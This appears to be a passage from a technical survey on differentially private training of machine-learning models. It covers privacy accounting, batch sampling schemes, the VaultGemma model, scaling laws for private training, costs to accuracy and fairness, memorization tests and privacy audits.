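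**Privacy-loss distributions** keep the whole distribution of the loss instead of summarizing it. From 2018, researchers stored this distribution as a histogram and repeatedly combined histograms to compute the distribution of the total loss. From 2020, they did this with the fast Fourier transform, rounding so that they never understate the loss. According to Feldman and Shenfeld (2026), in *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT*, this is now the standard way to analyse DP-SGD.

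The histogram is unnecessary for full-batch Gaussian steps, because 1,000 steps with noise multiplier 50 are exactly as private as one step with noise multiplier 50/√1,000, or about 1.58. The exact formula for a single Gaussian step then gives ε ≈ 2.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

Since a δ of 0.01 is far too lax, a fair comparison puts all the methods at the same δ:

| Accounting method | ε at δ ≈ 0.01 | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
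|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 97 | 122 |
| Advanced composition | 25 | 36 |
| Zero-concentrated DP | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Exact Gaussian formula | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Every row describes the same training run with the same noise, and only the analysis improves. Developers usually use the better analysis to add less noise. To certify ε = 3.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ by advanced composition, they would need a noise multiplier of about 340 instead of 50.

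### Why random batches help

So far every step has used the whole dataset. If each step uses a random batch instead, a given record is usually absent, and a step that leaves out the record reveals nothing about it. This effect is called privacy amplification by subsampling.

Suppose a record enters the batch with probability q. Let P be the distribution of the noisy sum when it does and Q the distribution when it doesn't. An attacker who cannot see the batch has to distinguish the mixture qP + (1 − q)Q from Q alone. If P is never more than e^ε times Q, then the mixture is never more than 1 + q(e^ε − 1) times Q, and a similar argument covers the other direction. The step's ε therefore falls to

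ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

With q = 0.01, an ε of 1 drops to about 0.017, close to q × ε. An ε of 8 drops only to 3.4, because e⁸ is so large that even a 1% chance of being in the batch is a serious risk. Sampling therefore reduces ε by a much larger factor when a step is already fairly private than when it has little noise. Ertan and van Dijk prove a lower bound on the noise multiplier needed for any meaningful guarantee.

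The gain over a whole run can be large. Abadi and colleagues considered 10,000 steps with σ = 4 and q = 0.01. Without sampling, this run would have an ε above 400 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With sampling, advanced composition gives an ε of 9.34 and the moments accountant gives 1.26. After 40,000 steps, they give 24.22 and 2.55.

Sampling lowers ε for a given σ, but a smaller batch also has a smaller gradient sum, so the same noise distorts it more. A batch with 4% of the data and σ = 2 has the same noise relative to its sum as the full dataset with σ = 50, and its ε over 1,000 steps is also similar, a little under 3. Sampling mainly saves computation, since each step needs one twenty-fifth as many gradients.

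Amplification requires that the attacker not know which steps used the record, and even the size of a batch can reveal this. Feldman and colleagues point out that when many phones send in contributions, the server that adds them up can often count the messages. An attacker who knows this count and who else took part can tell whether the one remaining person did, so the standard analysis no longer applies.

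### Shuffled data, Poisson accounting

The calculation above assumes Poisson subsampling, in which every record enters every batch independently with probability q. Batch sizes therefore vary from step to step. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size, so that each record appears exactly once per pass over the data (an epoch).

In 2016, Abadi and colleagues stated that they shuffled their data for efficiency but assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. Many later projects also shuffled their data and reported the ε for Poisson batches. Opacus, a PyTorch library, is an exception that offers true Poisson subsampling. Shuffling is practical because fetching random records from a dataset too large for memory is slow, and some software has to recompile the whole computation whenever the batch size changes.

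Everyone assumed that the difference was small. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that it can be enormous. They compared the two schemes over one epoch of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶:

| Noise multiplier | ε with Poisson batches | ε with shuffled batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.994 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, processing the records in a fixed, known order gives an ε of about 10.997, so shuffling them adds almost no privacy. The accountant also affects the bound on ε, which for the Poisson batches is 3.43 with Rényi accounting and 1.96 with the privacy-loss distribution.

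The leak comes from the equal batch sizes. Suppose the target's record contributes +1 to the sum of its batch, and every other record contributes −1. A batch of b records adds up to −b without the target and −b + 2 with it, because the target takes another record's place. If a blank replaces the target, the sum is −b + 1. The other batches provide a baseline of −b, and the target's batch differs from it by 2.

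With Poisson batches, including the target's example doesn't remove anyone else's, so the attacker has to find a shift of 1 among 10,000 noisy sums. At σ = 0.5, noise alone raises about 230 of the sums by more than 1, but it raises any of them by more than 2 in only about a quarter of runs. A shift of 2 is therefore much easier to detect than a shift of 1.

The differential privacy guarantee must hold for every dataset, including contrived ones like this, so the reported ε is wrong for shuffled training in these settings. Real gradients rarely line up so neatly. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) examines how much such models leak under actual attacks, which is separate from what can be proved about them.

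At sufficiently large ε, however, shuffling is more private than Poisson subsampling, because a record can enter a Poisson-sampled run many times by chance. Nobody knows the exact ε of shuffled training. The figures from Chua and colleagues are lower limits, and the provable upper limits are often no better than those for unshuffled data. Some common data loaders shuffle only partially, by picking at random from a buffer that holds part of the dataset, and nobody has a good analysis of that method.

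### Repairs

The most direct fix is to implement Poisson subsampling. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues set a maximum batch size B, discard random examples from any batch that exceeds it and fill smaller batches with blanks, so that every batch has the same size. This can differ from true Poisson subsampling only if some batch exceeds B, so they add the probability of that, multiplied by 1 + e^ε, to δ. For an expected batch of 1,000 examples, a maximum of about 1,300 keeps the addition negligible over 10,000 steps at ε = 5, but blanks then fill nearly a quarter of an average batch.

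Chua and colleagues tested the scheme on 46 million records of online advertisements, where the model predicts whether someone will click. At the same noise level, truncated Poisson batches gave about the same accuracy as shuffled ones. When ε was small, the shuffled models needed more noise for the same guarantee and were then less accurate, even under an optimistic estimate of their privacy. Developers can therefore account for privacy correctly here with little loss of accuracy if they also change the sampling, and the main burden is the engineering work.

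Truncation also has a subtler effect on privacy. Removing one record from an overfull batch lets another take its place, so the sum can shift by two gradients instead of one. Ganesh (2025), in *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling*, counts this doubled shift only to the extent that overflow is likely. This allows a lower maximum batch size, which wastes less computation on blanks. Feldman and colleagues avoid the doubling by adding a random number of blank records to each batch before truncating it. With the total fixed, a removed record is replaced by a blank instead of another person's record. The blanks also hide the true batch size from a server that counts messages. In their tests, the extra privacy loss was below 1% once the average number of blanks matched the natural variation in batch size, about 32 for an expected batch of 1,000.

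One drawback of Poisson subsampling is that records take part unequally. In a run of one epoch, about 37% of records never enter a batch. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) instead assigns each record independently to one randomly chosen batch. Every record then appears exactly once, as with shuffling, but the batch sizes vary, so the other records reveal nothing about which batch holds the target record. The scheme is at least as private as shuffling at every setting, and at practical settings it is about as private as Poisson subsampling or better. Its accuracy is similar to shuffling's at the same noise level.

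Random allocation generalizes this by using each record in k randomly chosen steps out of t. Shenfeld and Feldman (2025) proved in *Privacy Amplification by Random Allocation* that it is at least as private as Poisson subsampling at a rate only slightly above k/t. Dong and Özgür (2026) found in *Less Random, More Private* that it can be more private than Poisson subsampling, although it is less random. They attribute this to differences in how often records are used. With 1,000 steps and q = 0.01, Poisson subsampling uses a record 10 times on average, but about one record in 40 is used 17 times or more. When the noise is low, the privacy loss depends mostly on this count, so the records with high counts determine ε. Random allocation avoids high counts by using every record exactly 10 times. Across more than 60 realistic settings, it reduced the noise multiplier needed for the same guarantee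 by up to 9.6%. With high noise, the two schemes are about equally private.

Privacy loss is harder to calculate under random allocation because the steps are not independent. A record in one batch is less likely to be in the next. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* examines where on the privacy curve random allocation is at least as private as Poisson subsampling and where it is less private. Some early methods estimated the privacy loss by simulating it many times, which is slow when δ is small. Feldman and Shenfeld's method computes the privacy loss distribution for a single round of allocation in a fraction of a second. In one distributed training example, it also lowered the proven ε from 0.985 to 0.92 at δ = 10⁻⁶ with the same noise.

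Large projects have begun to use such repairs. Feldman and colleagues report that recent large language models trained with differential privacy used truncated Poisson batches. Google has also released the components it used to train its differentially private model VaultGemma, including batch selection, clipping, noise and accounting. Balle and McKenna (2025), in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*, warn that DP-SGD is difficult to implement correctly at that scale. An error in the sampling doesn't stop training or make the model visibly worse, so a developer could easily miss it.

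### What else uses up the budget

A privacy accountant covers only the training steps entered into it. Developers usually train several versions with different step sizes, batch sizes or clipping norms and keep the best. Every version uses the private data, so the choice among them can reveal information about that data. The simplest correct way to account for this is to add up the privacy losses of all the runs. If a developer tries 20 settings, each with the 1,000 full-batch steps from above, ρ rises from 0.2 to 4, and ε from 3.2 to about 17.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

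That total would cover the release of all 20 models. Abadi and colleagues note that tighter results exist for releasing only the best one. A developer can also reduce the privacy loss from tuning by trying fewer settings, or avoid it by tuning on public data. Any other use of the private data also counts toward the budget. Abadi and colleagues first compressed their images with a statistical method fitted to the training data, so they added noise to that calculation and included it in the budget. They recommend using the median gradient norm to choose C, and measuring that median on private data would also require adding noise and counting the privacy loss.

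A developer who decides how much noise to add or how long to train while watching the results can break the assumptions behind the usual composition theorems. Abadi and colleagues fixed the number of steps and the privacy parameters in advance. Privacy accounting methods exist for adaptive choices, but they need different proofs.

Publishing intermediate versions from a single run adds no privacy loss, because the analysis already assumes that the attacker sees every step. Training again on the same records does add to the loss. If a company repeats the 1,000-step run every month and releases each model, after a year ρ is 2.4 and ε is about 12.9. The first model on its own still has an ε of 3.2, but an attacker can compare all twelve models, and the losses for a record used in every run add up and don't shrink with time. To stay within a fixed budget, the company has to plan for all the releases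 in advance, use more noise in each one, or stop training on the old records.

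## How much accuracy does private training cost?

Private training tends to lose more accuracy when the model is large relative to its data. Small models may lose almost none. In *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on tables of personal records, for example to predict income, and sometimes nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary training. The classifiers had few parameters relative to the size of the datasets, and a few dozen training steps were often enough. Language models have far more parameters and need many thousands of steps, and they lose much more accuracy.

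### VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in 2025. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it in *VaultGemma* as the largest open-weight language model (one whose parameters anyone can download) trained with differential privacy from the start. Developers often apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning on sensitive data, which leaves the pre-training data unprotected. VaultGemma's guarantee covers its pre-training data, the same 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles that Google used to train Gemma 2 without differential privacy.

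| Setting | VaultGemma |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Privacy unit | one sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier | 0.614 |

The run used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips and processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over the data. Sinha and colleagues kept the sequences short to make such large batches feasible.

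The guarantee applies to each copy of a repeated sequence separately, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times. The rule for groups of records gives seven copies of a sequence a combined ε of 14 and a δ of about 0.0001. Whoever wrote a repeated document may therefore have much less protection than ε = 2 suggests.

Sinha and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

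| Benchmark | Task | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | pick the sensible continuation of a text | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy | answer school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Social IQa | reason about everyday social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA | answer trivia questions without options | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Each HellaSwag question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. VaultGemma scores 14 points above that, and Gemma 3 scores 36 points above it. The loss is even larger on TriviaQA, where a model has to recall the answer. VaultGemma gets fewer than a third as many questions right there as Gemma 3 does.

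Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. This slightly overstates the models' usefulness, since GPT-2 was already six years old and scores nine points higher than VaultGemma on HellaSwag. Gemma 3 is also an imperfect control because VaultGemma uses the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2, so part of the gap may reflect other improvements in Gemma 3. A 2026 paper by Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, still used VaultGemma as its example of a privately pre-trained model.

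### Why private training favours small models and large batches

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, so developers can plan a large training run from small ones. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out such laws for private training in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. Google planned VaultGemma with a refined version of these laws, and the model's final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

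The laws rely on one quantity:

noise-batch ratio = noise multiplier / batch size

The ratio is the amount of noise left on each parameter after DP-SGD divides by the batch size, measured in clipping norms. For VaultGemma it is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Because the noise affects all billion parameters, its total length is the ratio times the square root of the number of parameters, or about 0.04, while the average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. With a batch of 1,000 and the same noise multiplier, the noise would have a length of about 19, far larger than the gradient. A smaller batch would allow a somewhat lower noise multiplier for the same ε, because each sequence would be used less often, but the reduction would be far smaller than the roughly 500-fold cut needed to offset the smaller batch.

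The same arithmetic explains why private models should be small. Making a model ten times larger makes the noise about three times longer, while clipping holds the gradient to the same maximum length. A smaller model also leaves more computing power for larger batches. McKenna and colleagues estimate the cost of a run as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × steps

With the same amount of compute, a model with a tenth of the parameters can train on batches ten times as large, which can reduce the noise-batch ratio almost tenfold.

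To find out how far to go in this direction, McKenna and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They used 18 noise levels and a fixed batch size of 1,024. They then used a privacy accountant to calculate which combinations of ε, dataset size and batch size would produce each noise level. This saved a lot of computation, but it assumes that batch size matters only through the noise, which may understate the benefit of large batches.

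With 10²² operations and data from 100 million people, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for the best non-private model trained with the same amount of computation. Ordinary training works well with about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas private training at ε between 1 and 10 typically needs 1,000 to 100,000. VaultGemma used about 53,000.

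Developers who plan a private training run by the rules for non-private training waste most of their computing power. McKenna and colleagues compared three fixed plans, each using 10¹⁹ operations, on data from 10 million people. The plan closest to ordinary practice, a 335-million-parameter model with batches of 1,295, performed very badly at most values of ε. A plan based on their scaling laws for private training matched the best of the three with a fifth of the computation.

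Loosening the privacy budget helps less than expected. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best number of tokens per parameter behaved more like it does at ε = 1 than without privacy.

Computing power, data and privacy budget can substitute for one another only up to a point. When batches are small, doubling the batch size nearly halves the noise-batch ratio. As batches grow, each record takes part in more of them, so the noise multiplier has to rise and eventually cancels the gain. McKenna and colleagues cite a rough rule that returns start to diminish at a batch size of about N√(ε/T), for N records and T steps. More data or a larger ε raises this batch size, but neither helps much without enough computing power for larger batches. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss stops improving at about 10²⁰ operations and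 a model of 114 million parameters, whereas ordinary training has shown no such ceiling even at very large scales.

For VaultGemma, whose training data had about 13 billion sequences, the rule gives a batch size of roughly 57 million, a hundred times what Google used. More computing power would therefore probably have improved the model without changing its privacy guarantee. To train a billion-parameter model optimally, McKenna and colleagues suggest using data from a billion people, an ε of about 10, and 10²³ operations. They note that ordinary scaling laws would recommend a model of about 20 billion parameters instead.

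### A lower limit on the noise

Large batches would matter less if developers could simply add less noise. Ertan and van Dijk prove that there is a limit to this. They consider one pass over shuffled data, divided into M steps. Either the noise multiplier satisfies

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

or the distance κ between the privacy curve and the line for random guessing satisfies

κ ≥ (1/√8) × (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

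At M = 1,000, the noise threshold is about 0.27. With less noise than that, κ is at least 0.32, so an attacker who starts with even odds can guess correctly at least 72% of the time whether a record was in the data.

The proof describes an attack. The standard worst-case attacker knows enough to subtract everything from each noisy sum except the target's contribution and the noise, which leaves M numbers, one per step. These are all pure noise if the target's record is absent, but one is higher by 1/σ standard deviations of the noise if it is present. The attacker looks only at the largest number. With noise alone, the largest of M numbers is usually close to √(2 ln M) standard deviations, or 3.7 for 1,000 steps, and a shift bigger than that tends to stand out. At σ = 0.27 the shift is also 3.7. An attacker who says "present" whenever the largest number exceeds 3.7 will say so about 55% of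 the time when the record is present and about 10% of the time when it is absent.

Adding steps hardly helps, because the largest random value grows slowly with their number. With a million steps, the threshold is still 0.19. Poisson subsampling has the same threshold, but its minimum leakage below that threshold is about a third lower because a record may never enter a batch.

The leakage bound in the theorem at M = 1,000 corresponds to an ε of at least 0.96, a value many people would regard as strong privacy, but the actual ε near the threshold is much higher. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Ertan and van Dijk ran an existing accountant for shuffled data at the threshold noise and a batch size of 128. It gave an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass and 219 after 25 passes.

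Even this noise, which is too low for a useful guarantee, reduces accuracy considerably. After 25 passes over shuffled data, a standard image classifier had these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Batch size | Threshold σ | Accuracy without noise or clipping | Accuracy with DP-SGD at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

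On a news classification task, private training with batches of 128 reduced the accuracy of a language model with 136 million parameters from 91.4% to 82.6%. Larger batches narrow the gap, as the scaling laws predict. But if the number of passes over the data is fixed, larger batches also mean fewer training steps, and at a batch size of 4,096 the ordinary model hasn't finished learning.

A careful developer would probably lose less accuracy than these experiments suggest. Ertan and van Dijk chose the training settings for the noiseless model and kept them for private training, adjusting only the clipping norm. They wanted to show that the threshold noise is already harmful, not to reach the best possible accuracy.

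VaultGemma's noise multiplier is 0.614, well above the limit of 0.22 for the roughly 25,000 steps in one pass over its data. The model could be trained with that much noise because each batch spread it across half a million gradients. The limit therefore doesn't rule out private training, but it does mean developers must use larger batches to reduce the effect of the noise, which takes more computing power.

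Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumed attacker, not to DP-SGD itself. Someone who sees only the finished model may learn much less than someone who sees every update, and the worst case also requires a record whose gradient reaches the clipping norm. They suggest seeking weaker but still rigorous definitions of privacy, such as ones that protect typical datasets rather than every conceivable one. Until someone proves such a guarantee for neural networks, a developer who wants to state an ε has to add enough noise to protect against an attacker who sees every update.

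### More false statements

VaultGemma's low TriviaQA score suggests that private training particularly harms the learning of facts. Ramesh and colleagues tested this with GPT-J, an ordinary model with 6 billion parameters whose pre-training data ends in 2020. They fine-tuned it on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that included newer articles on science and AI, then gave it the titles of those newer articles and had it write the text. Another language model split each text into separate claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that passed:

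| Version of GPT-J | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the scores by 4 to 5 points, and private fine-tuning lost most or all of that gain. At ε = 8, the model was no better on AI topics than before fine-tuning. The differences are small, and the one at ε = 16 on AI topics is not statistically significant. However, five computer science students rated claims from 30 pairs of texts on AI topics, and in the more accurate half the source article supported 54% of the claims without privacy but only 32% at ε = 16. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what GPT-J had learned in pre-training.

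Developers can easily miss this loss of factual accuracy because many evaluate a private language model by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Models fine-tuned at ε = 16 often had better perplexity than the non-private version on the same topics but still made more false claims.

Pre-training with differential privacy did more harm. Ramesh and colleagues compared VaultGemma with the ordinary 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which is a better control than Gemma 3 because it was trained on the same mixture of data, though it is about twice as large as VaultGemma. On science topics, 50.3% of Gemma 2's claims passed, compared with 39.5% for VaultGemma. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data predates all of those articles. On AI topics, Gemma 2 scored 49.4%, VaultGemma 43.2% and GPT-2 only 27.7%, so VaultGemma did learn some newer facts.

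When the private models had not learned a fact, they spread their probability over more possible next tokens instead of saying nothing, which makes a wrong name or date more likely. On unfamiliar material, private training also changed how the model ranked the candidate tokens, so always picking the most probable one would not fully solve the problem.

Ramesh and colleagues then measured how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the training data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none, even those that appeared 900 times in total.

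These thresholds come from a small experiment with five facts at each frequency, and they should not carry over to large runs. VaultGemma, with an ε of 2, was still able to answer 11% of the trivia questions because it trained on far more data with far larger batches. The direction of the effect follows from the guarantee. If a fact appears in only one training sequence, a strong limit on that sequence's influence also limits how well the model can learn the fact, whether it is a patient's diagnosis or the date of a battle.

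### Memory, computing time and tuning

DP-SGD needs the length of each example's gradient in order to clip it. The simplest way to get it is to compute and store each gradient separately, which for a billion-parameter model means another billion numbers per example. Newer software avoids storing them all by making two passes. The first calculates only the lengths. If a gradient is longer than the clipping norm C, the software multiplies that example's loss by C divided by the gradient's length. The second pass computes the gradient of the total loss, which equals the sum of the clipped gradients.

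For long texts, even calculating the gradient lengths takes a lot of memory, which grows with the square of the text's length or with the full size of a layer, whichever is smaller. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, estimate the gradient lengths instead, by projecting each gradient onto about 32 random directions. Memory then grows only in proportion to the text's length. An estimate that is too low lets a gradient slightly exceed the clipping norm, so they proved a new privacy guarantee that allows for such errors and found that it requires hardly any extra noise. When they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on long documents, the method performed as well as exact clipping. For the largest linear layer, it needed up to 40% less memory and half the computation.

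Private models also need their own tuning, because the best step size for an ordinary model is usually wrong for a private one. Trying many settings on a large model is slow. In ordinary training, a technique called maximal update parametrization makes it possible to find the step size on a small model and use it on a wider one. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) show in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* that this transfer fails with DP-SGD. As layers get wider, the noise grows but the clipped gradient does not, so the wider model's updates are noisier relative to the gradient.

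They fix this by adding more noise to the small model until the ratio of noise to signal in every layer matches the large model's. If the large model's layers are four times as wide, this takes about twice the noise. They chose the step size for a GPT-2 model with 788 million parameters by tuning one with 76 million, which reduced the theoretical computation by about 90% and the time per run from 30 minutes to 11. The test used a small collection of Shakespeare's text, and the method doesn't yet cover models that differ in depth. Wang and colleagues also leave the privacy loss from this search out of their reported ε of 2. They assume the developer either tunes on public data or uses a private selection method, and they calculate that private selection would add little to the total.

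### Unequal losses

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups of people. In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for groups with few examples in the training data, in tasks that included classifying faces by gender and age. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews later studies that found the same effect even with slight imbalances and loose privacy budgets. A strict budget can make accuracy more equal across groups, but only because the model becomes less accurate for everyone. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) builds on the 2019 finding and proposes judging a privacy budget partly by how evenly it affects different groups.

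Small groups are at a disadvantage because private training adds equally strong noise to every entry of the summed gradient, however few examples contribute to it. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 examples in a batch come from a small group, and the model needs a certain parameter only to classify that group. The group's clipped gradients can add at most 50 times the clipping norm to that parameter's entry, while the other 950 examples can add up to 950 times the clipping norm to the entry of a parameter that serves them. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves for a simple type of network that the error due to privacy falls as a group's share of the data rises.

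Clipping is another cause of unequal accuracy loss. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that underrepresented groups tend to have longer gradients, which clipping shortens more. Later researchers showed that even a majority group can lose more accuracy if its data is more complex and produces longer gradients. Others attribute most of the difference to the way clipping changes the average gradient's direction, as it did in the three-example batch in the last section.

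Researchers still disagree about whether the conflict is inherent. De Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that much of the problem came from training private models with settings chosen for ordinary ones. When they used settings chosen for private training, the unequal effect mostly disappeared. Demelius and colleagues tested this claim on tabular and image datasets, mostly at ε = 5, with up to 384 combinations of settings per dataset. Tuning often improved the balance between accuracy and fairness but did not reliably remove the unequal losses. A method that scales all gradients by the same factor to preserve their direction worked well only with some settings.

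The two studies also used different measures. De Oliveira and colleagues measured how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, while most earlier researchers compared accuracy. On an income prediction task, Demelius and colleagues found that DP-SGD widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in ranking quality. A developer who checks only one measure can therefore miss a disparity.

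Yaghini and colleagues instead built a fairness requirement into training. The developer sets a limit, for example that the share of positive predictions may differ by at most 10 percentage points between groups. This limit depends on whole groups, but DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every example. At each step, their method makes a noisy count of the model's predictions for each group. It uses this count to check the limit and calculate each example's contribution, so the only additional privacy loss comes from the counts. On photographs of celebrities, a neural network reached 90% accuracy at ε = 1 with a 10-point gap between groups, compared with 95% for a non-private model.

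Yaghini and colleagues conclude that privacy and fairness may conflict less than people believed. Their results support this for the kinds of fairness they tested, mainly equal rates of positive predictions and of missed positive cases. Those results don't show that private training reduces accuracy equally for every group, because a model can give two groups equal shares of positive predictions and still be wrong more often about one of them. A 2023 study by Berrada and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing error rates between groups, and found no major conflict in private image classifiers that generalize well. Clipping alone can still prevent a model from meeting a strict requirement. When Yaghini and colleagues removed the noise and required a classifier to miss no positive cases, it failed at every clipping norm below 12.5.

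## Does a privately trained model still leak?

Google gave up a good deal of accuracy to train VaultGemma privately. Two teams have tested how much of its training text the model still reproduces, and their results seem to conflict.

### Two tests of VaultGemma

Both teams gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and compared its continuation with the real next 50. Google's own test, described in *VaultGemma*, used about a million passages sampled at random from the training data. The model reproduced none of the continuations, even when up to 10% of the text was allowed to differ, while every Gemma model without differential privacy reproduced some. Because the sample was random and had no matches, the model very likely reproduces fewer than three in a million such passages.

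Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, went looking for the passages most at risk. They chose 14,460 that occur at least five times in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of text, and whose first half has only one continuation there. The table shows the share that each model completed:

| Model | Exact | Less than 10% different | Exact in at least one of five attempts |
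|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not reported |

VaultGemma reproduced about 30% fewer training passages than Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data. Some of that gap may be because Gemma 2 2B is larger, since larger models memorize more.

The 7.6% may include text that VaultGemma predicted without having memorized it. Cooper and colleagues showed with Wikipedia endings that a model can complete text it never saw, and Diwan and colleagues did not run their own test on unseen text for comparison. Google has not released the training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether it contained the tested passages, or how often. But ordinary prediction cannot explain every case. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking code of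 40 characters, VaultGemma correctly output the other 20 characters, which it had about a one in 10²⁴ chance of guessing.

Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 short prompts such as "You can call Mark at". Two prompts produced details that matched real people, including an employee of a London council. The researchers don't count this as evidence of memorization because they couldn't check the training data.

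### Why both results fit the proof

VaultGemma's guarantee covers each copy of a repeated sequence separately, so it can hold even if the model reproduces a passage that appears in many sequences. If a passage appeared in 30 sequences and Google removed one, the model would still train on the other 29 and would probably reproduce the passage just as well.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) reports something similar under a different definition of privacy. The system generates text from many models trained on overlapping parts of the private data. An attacker could not tell whether the real dataset contained a planted string, but the system output the string at essentially the same rate either way.

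Only the rule for groups of records limits what all the copies reveal together. For the seven copies that Google's sampling allowed, it gives ε = 7 × 2 = 14 and δ = 7 × e¹² × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.25 × 10⁻⁴. The factor e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, so this bound hardly limits an attacker who wants to know whether the document was in the training data, but it still limits the reproduction of unpredictable text. If a model trained without the seven copies had a one-in-a-trillion chance of completing a passage, the copies could raise that chance to at most about 0.013%. With twelve or more copies, the calculated δ exceeds 1 and the rule gives no limit.

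If Google ran the training correctly, the passages that Diwan and colleagues extracted were mostly either fairly predictable or present in more than seven sequences. The second explanation is plausible because a passage that occurs five times in the Pile probably occurs in several web documents, and Google's sampling could repeat each of them. A random sample of passages mostly contains ones that occur once, and the limit of ε = 2 applies in full to those. Diwan and colleagues object that Google tested the text least likely to leak, but they don't claim that VaultGemma violates its guarantee.

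The group rule slightly overstates the risk from repeated records. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) derives the exact limit for δ = 0. With two copies at ε = 1, an attacker who starts with even odds can be right at most 82% of the time by this formula, compared with 88% under the group rule. With seven copies at ε = 2, both limits are above 99.9%, so the exact limit doesn't help VaultGemma.

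Che and colleagues also work out when differential privacy can stop an attacker from extracting a secret. If all possible values of the secret are equally likely and δ = 0, the number of values must be at least

e^ε × number of guesses / tolerated risk

For one guess and a risk of 1%, this is about 740 values at ε = 2 and 120 million at ε = 14. A random ten-digit number, with 10 billion possible values, therefore stays protected even in seven copies, but a seven-digit number, with 10 million, does not. An attacker who already knows a phone number's area code has only seven digits left to guess, which removes much of the protection.

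### Measuring leakage by attack

A privacy accountant computes an upper limit on ε. A privacy audit attacks the training procedure to find a lower limit. The auditor makes a canary, an unusual record such as a mislabelled photograph, which a model can hardly fit without memorizing it. They train many models with the canary and many without, then guess from each finished model whether it saw the canary, usually by checking whether the loss on it is low. Rearranging the limit on membership inference gives

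ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and says "present" for 30% of the first group and 5% of the second. The estimate of ε is ln(0.30/0.05), or about 1.8. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains that an auditor has to allow for chance by using confidence intervals for both rates. Doing so here lowers the estimate to about 1.4. If the result is above the claimed ε, the proof or the code has a mistake.

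An audit result below the claimed ε is normal. Even a perfect attack on 1,000 models of each kind would establish an ε of only about 5.6, because no errors in 1,000 attempts is compatible with an error rate of nearly 0.4%. The accountant's upper limit is also calculated for an attacker who watches every training step, while an auditor may see only the finished model. The auditor may also have chosen a weak canary, or the upper limit may be loose.

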